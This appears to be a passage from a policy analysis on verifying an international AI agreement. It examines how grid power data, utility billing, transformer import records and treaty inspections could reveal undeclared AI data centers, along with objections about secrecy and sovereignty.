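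Power data could also help inspectors check for undeclared chips at data centers that a country has declared. Inspectors would calculate how much power the declared chips should need and compare it with the actual draw. This is easier than a national search because the inspectors already know where to put the meter, but a mix of old and new chips would make the expected draw less certain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, none of which relies on monitoring the grid. One layer includes power sensors, but they measure chips inside known data centers. The paper treats satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because they are limited in scope or a government could get around them. It puts more weight on tracking chips and on people who might reveal a violation. It argues that hiding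 a data center underground would probably take more accomplices, any of whom could talk.

#### How strong the evidence on hidden sites is

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They base this partly on chip counts. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is too high to rule out much.

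The rest of their evidence is thinner. Their claim that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW relies on one study, by Joshua Clymer. His program found every site above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and the study didn't test deliberate concealment. The authors acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that there is large uncertainty about concealment. They add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows of. Their conclusion therefore describes a lack of evidence and doesn't show that a government could keep such a site secret.

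Their figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents is about twice what a site with current racks needs, so a hidden site could be harder to find than they assume. A large site that generates its own power, however, could be easier to find than they assume. They call it relatively straightforward to avoid power monitoring at any scale by generating electricity off the grid. That may be true at 1 MW, but not at 150 MW, where the generators leave traces of their own.

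### What access to grid records would add

With a utility's records, inspectors could resolve most false alarms without visiting the sites. They would compare the electricity passing through each flagged substation with the bills of the customers it serves. If a substation delivers 180 MW and the bills account for only 30 MW, the utility would have to explain the other 150 MW. If inspectors could use the records to rule out 95 of the 100 false alarms without wrongly clearing the hidden site, the chance that a remaining substation supplies that site would rise from 0.9% to 15%.

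A utility that answers to the government could hide a data center's load by inventing a factory and billing it for the power. Inspectors would therefore need to visit a random sample of customers and install their own meters at some substations. A false record would also have to match the utility's other records, such as the flows on neighboring lines, and more employees would have to know about the deception.

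Faster meters could narrow the list further. Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter can detect training even when an operator hides it within a declared workload of running finished models. In simulations, their program detected hidden training 96% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate. If those rates held at the flagged substations, only about one of the 100 false alarms would remain, and a substation still flagged would have about a 46% chance of being the right one. This estimate is optimistic because the simulations covered computing loads, not smelters or paper mills. A hidden site could also smooth its power draw, or run finished models instead of training new ones.

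Grid connection records list the customer, the voltage, the requested power and the date. Unlike meter readings, they could reveal a large connection before anyone used it. Many of the requests would be for projects that developers never built. The most suspicious entry would be a completed connection for a customer whom inspectors can't find.

Records of transformer sales would help most in countries that import their transformers. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to track AI chips and other important components. They base the idea on Blue Lantern, an American program that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A treaty could apply similar checks to large transformers. If a country imported 60 and inspectors found only 57, they could ask about the other three, whose ratings they would already know.

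### Inspections prompted by power evidence

Inspectors can use power data to find a suspicious site, but they have to go inside to learn what is using the electricity. Wasil and colleagues point to the challenge inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which a member can request at short notice if it suspects a violation. An AI treaty could let members request a similar inspection because of an unexplained load.

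Past treaties suggest such visits would be scarce. New START, a nuclear arms treaty, allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting all of the about 101 flagged substations would take more than five years, and a hidden data center could have finished its work by then. Inspectors would first have to use records to shorten the list.

The size of the inspection area also matters, because a buried cable can run many kilometers from a substation to the data center it supplies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometers. A circle of that size centered on the substation has a radius of about 18 km, so a single inspection could cover most of the area within reach of a 20 km cable.

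*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a series of steps for handling ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely and demand more intrusive checks. If doubts remained, they could call for a temporary shutdown of some computers or for partial penalties. For an unexplained load, inspectors could start by asking who pays for the electricity. Operators of most innocent sites could answer within a day, so inspectors could reserve visits for the few sites where nobody could.

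In February 1992, an IAEA team searched a state-owned site in Iraq's Salah al-Din province where UN officials suspected an underground reactor. Inspectors never found one in Iraq. The case is a limited precedent for an AI treaty, because Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, whereas governments would join the treaty voluntarily.

### Objections about secrecy and sovereignty

Governments have good reasons not to share this information. Grid records could reveal weapons plants and military bases, and would show an attacker which substations matter most. Scher and Thiergart add that a search for data centers would include those that run classified government networks, where foreign inspectors would be especially unwelcome. The recent strikes on the power supply at Natanz show why a country might want to keep such details secret.

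*Verifying International Agreements on AI* answers a similar worry about declaring the locations of AI data centers by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped the other side target them. That precedent is persuasive for a list of data centers but less so for the records of a whole grid, because hospitals, water supplies and the rest of the economy depend on the grid.

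A treaty could reduce the risk by limiting what inspectors see. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving them enough access to check for a violation but not enough to learn exactly what a site is doing. A sealed meter at a substation could report only whether the declared customers account for the total load. Inspectors would receive no map of the grid and no load curve for a military base. They would still need some visits, since the meter couldn't show whether a declared customer was real.

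Limited access doesn't help if a government refuses to let inspectors in at all. By June 1991, Iraq had turned David Kay's inspection team away from several sites (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors can already treat refusal as a sign of a more serious violation.

A government's refusal to admit inspectors is stronger evidence of a hidden data center if governments without one rarely refuse. Suppose 90% of governments with a hidden data center would turn inspectors away, but so would 30% of those protecting an ordinary military secret. A refusal would then triple the odds of a hidden data center. For a substation with steady power use and a portal nearby, the chance would rise from 7.5% to about 20%. That would justify further pressure on the government, but it would be a weak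 basis for sanctions or an attack.
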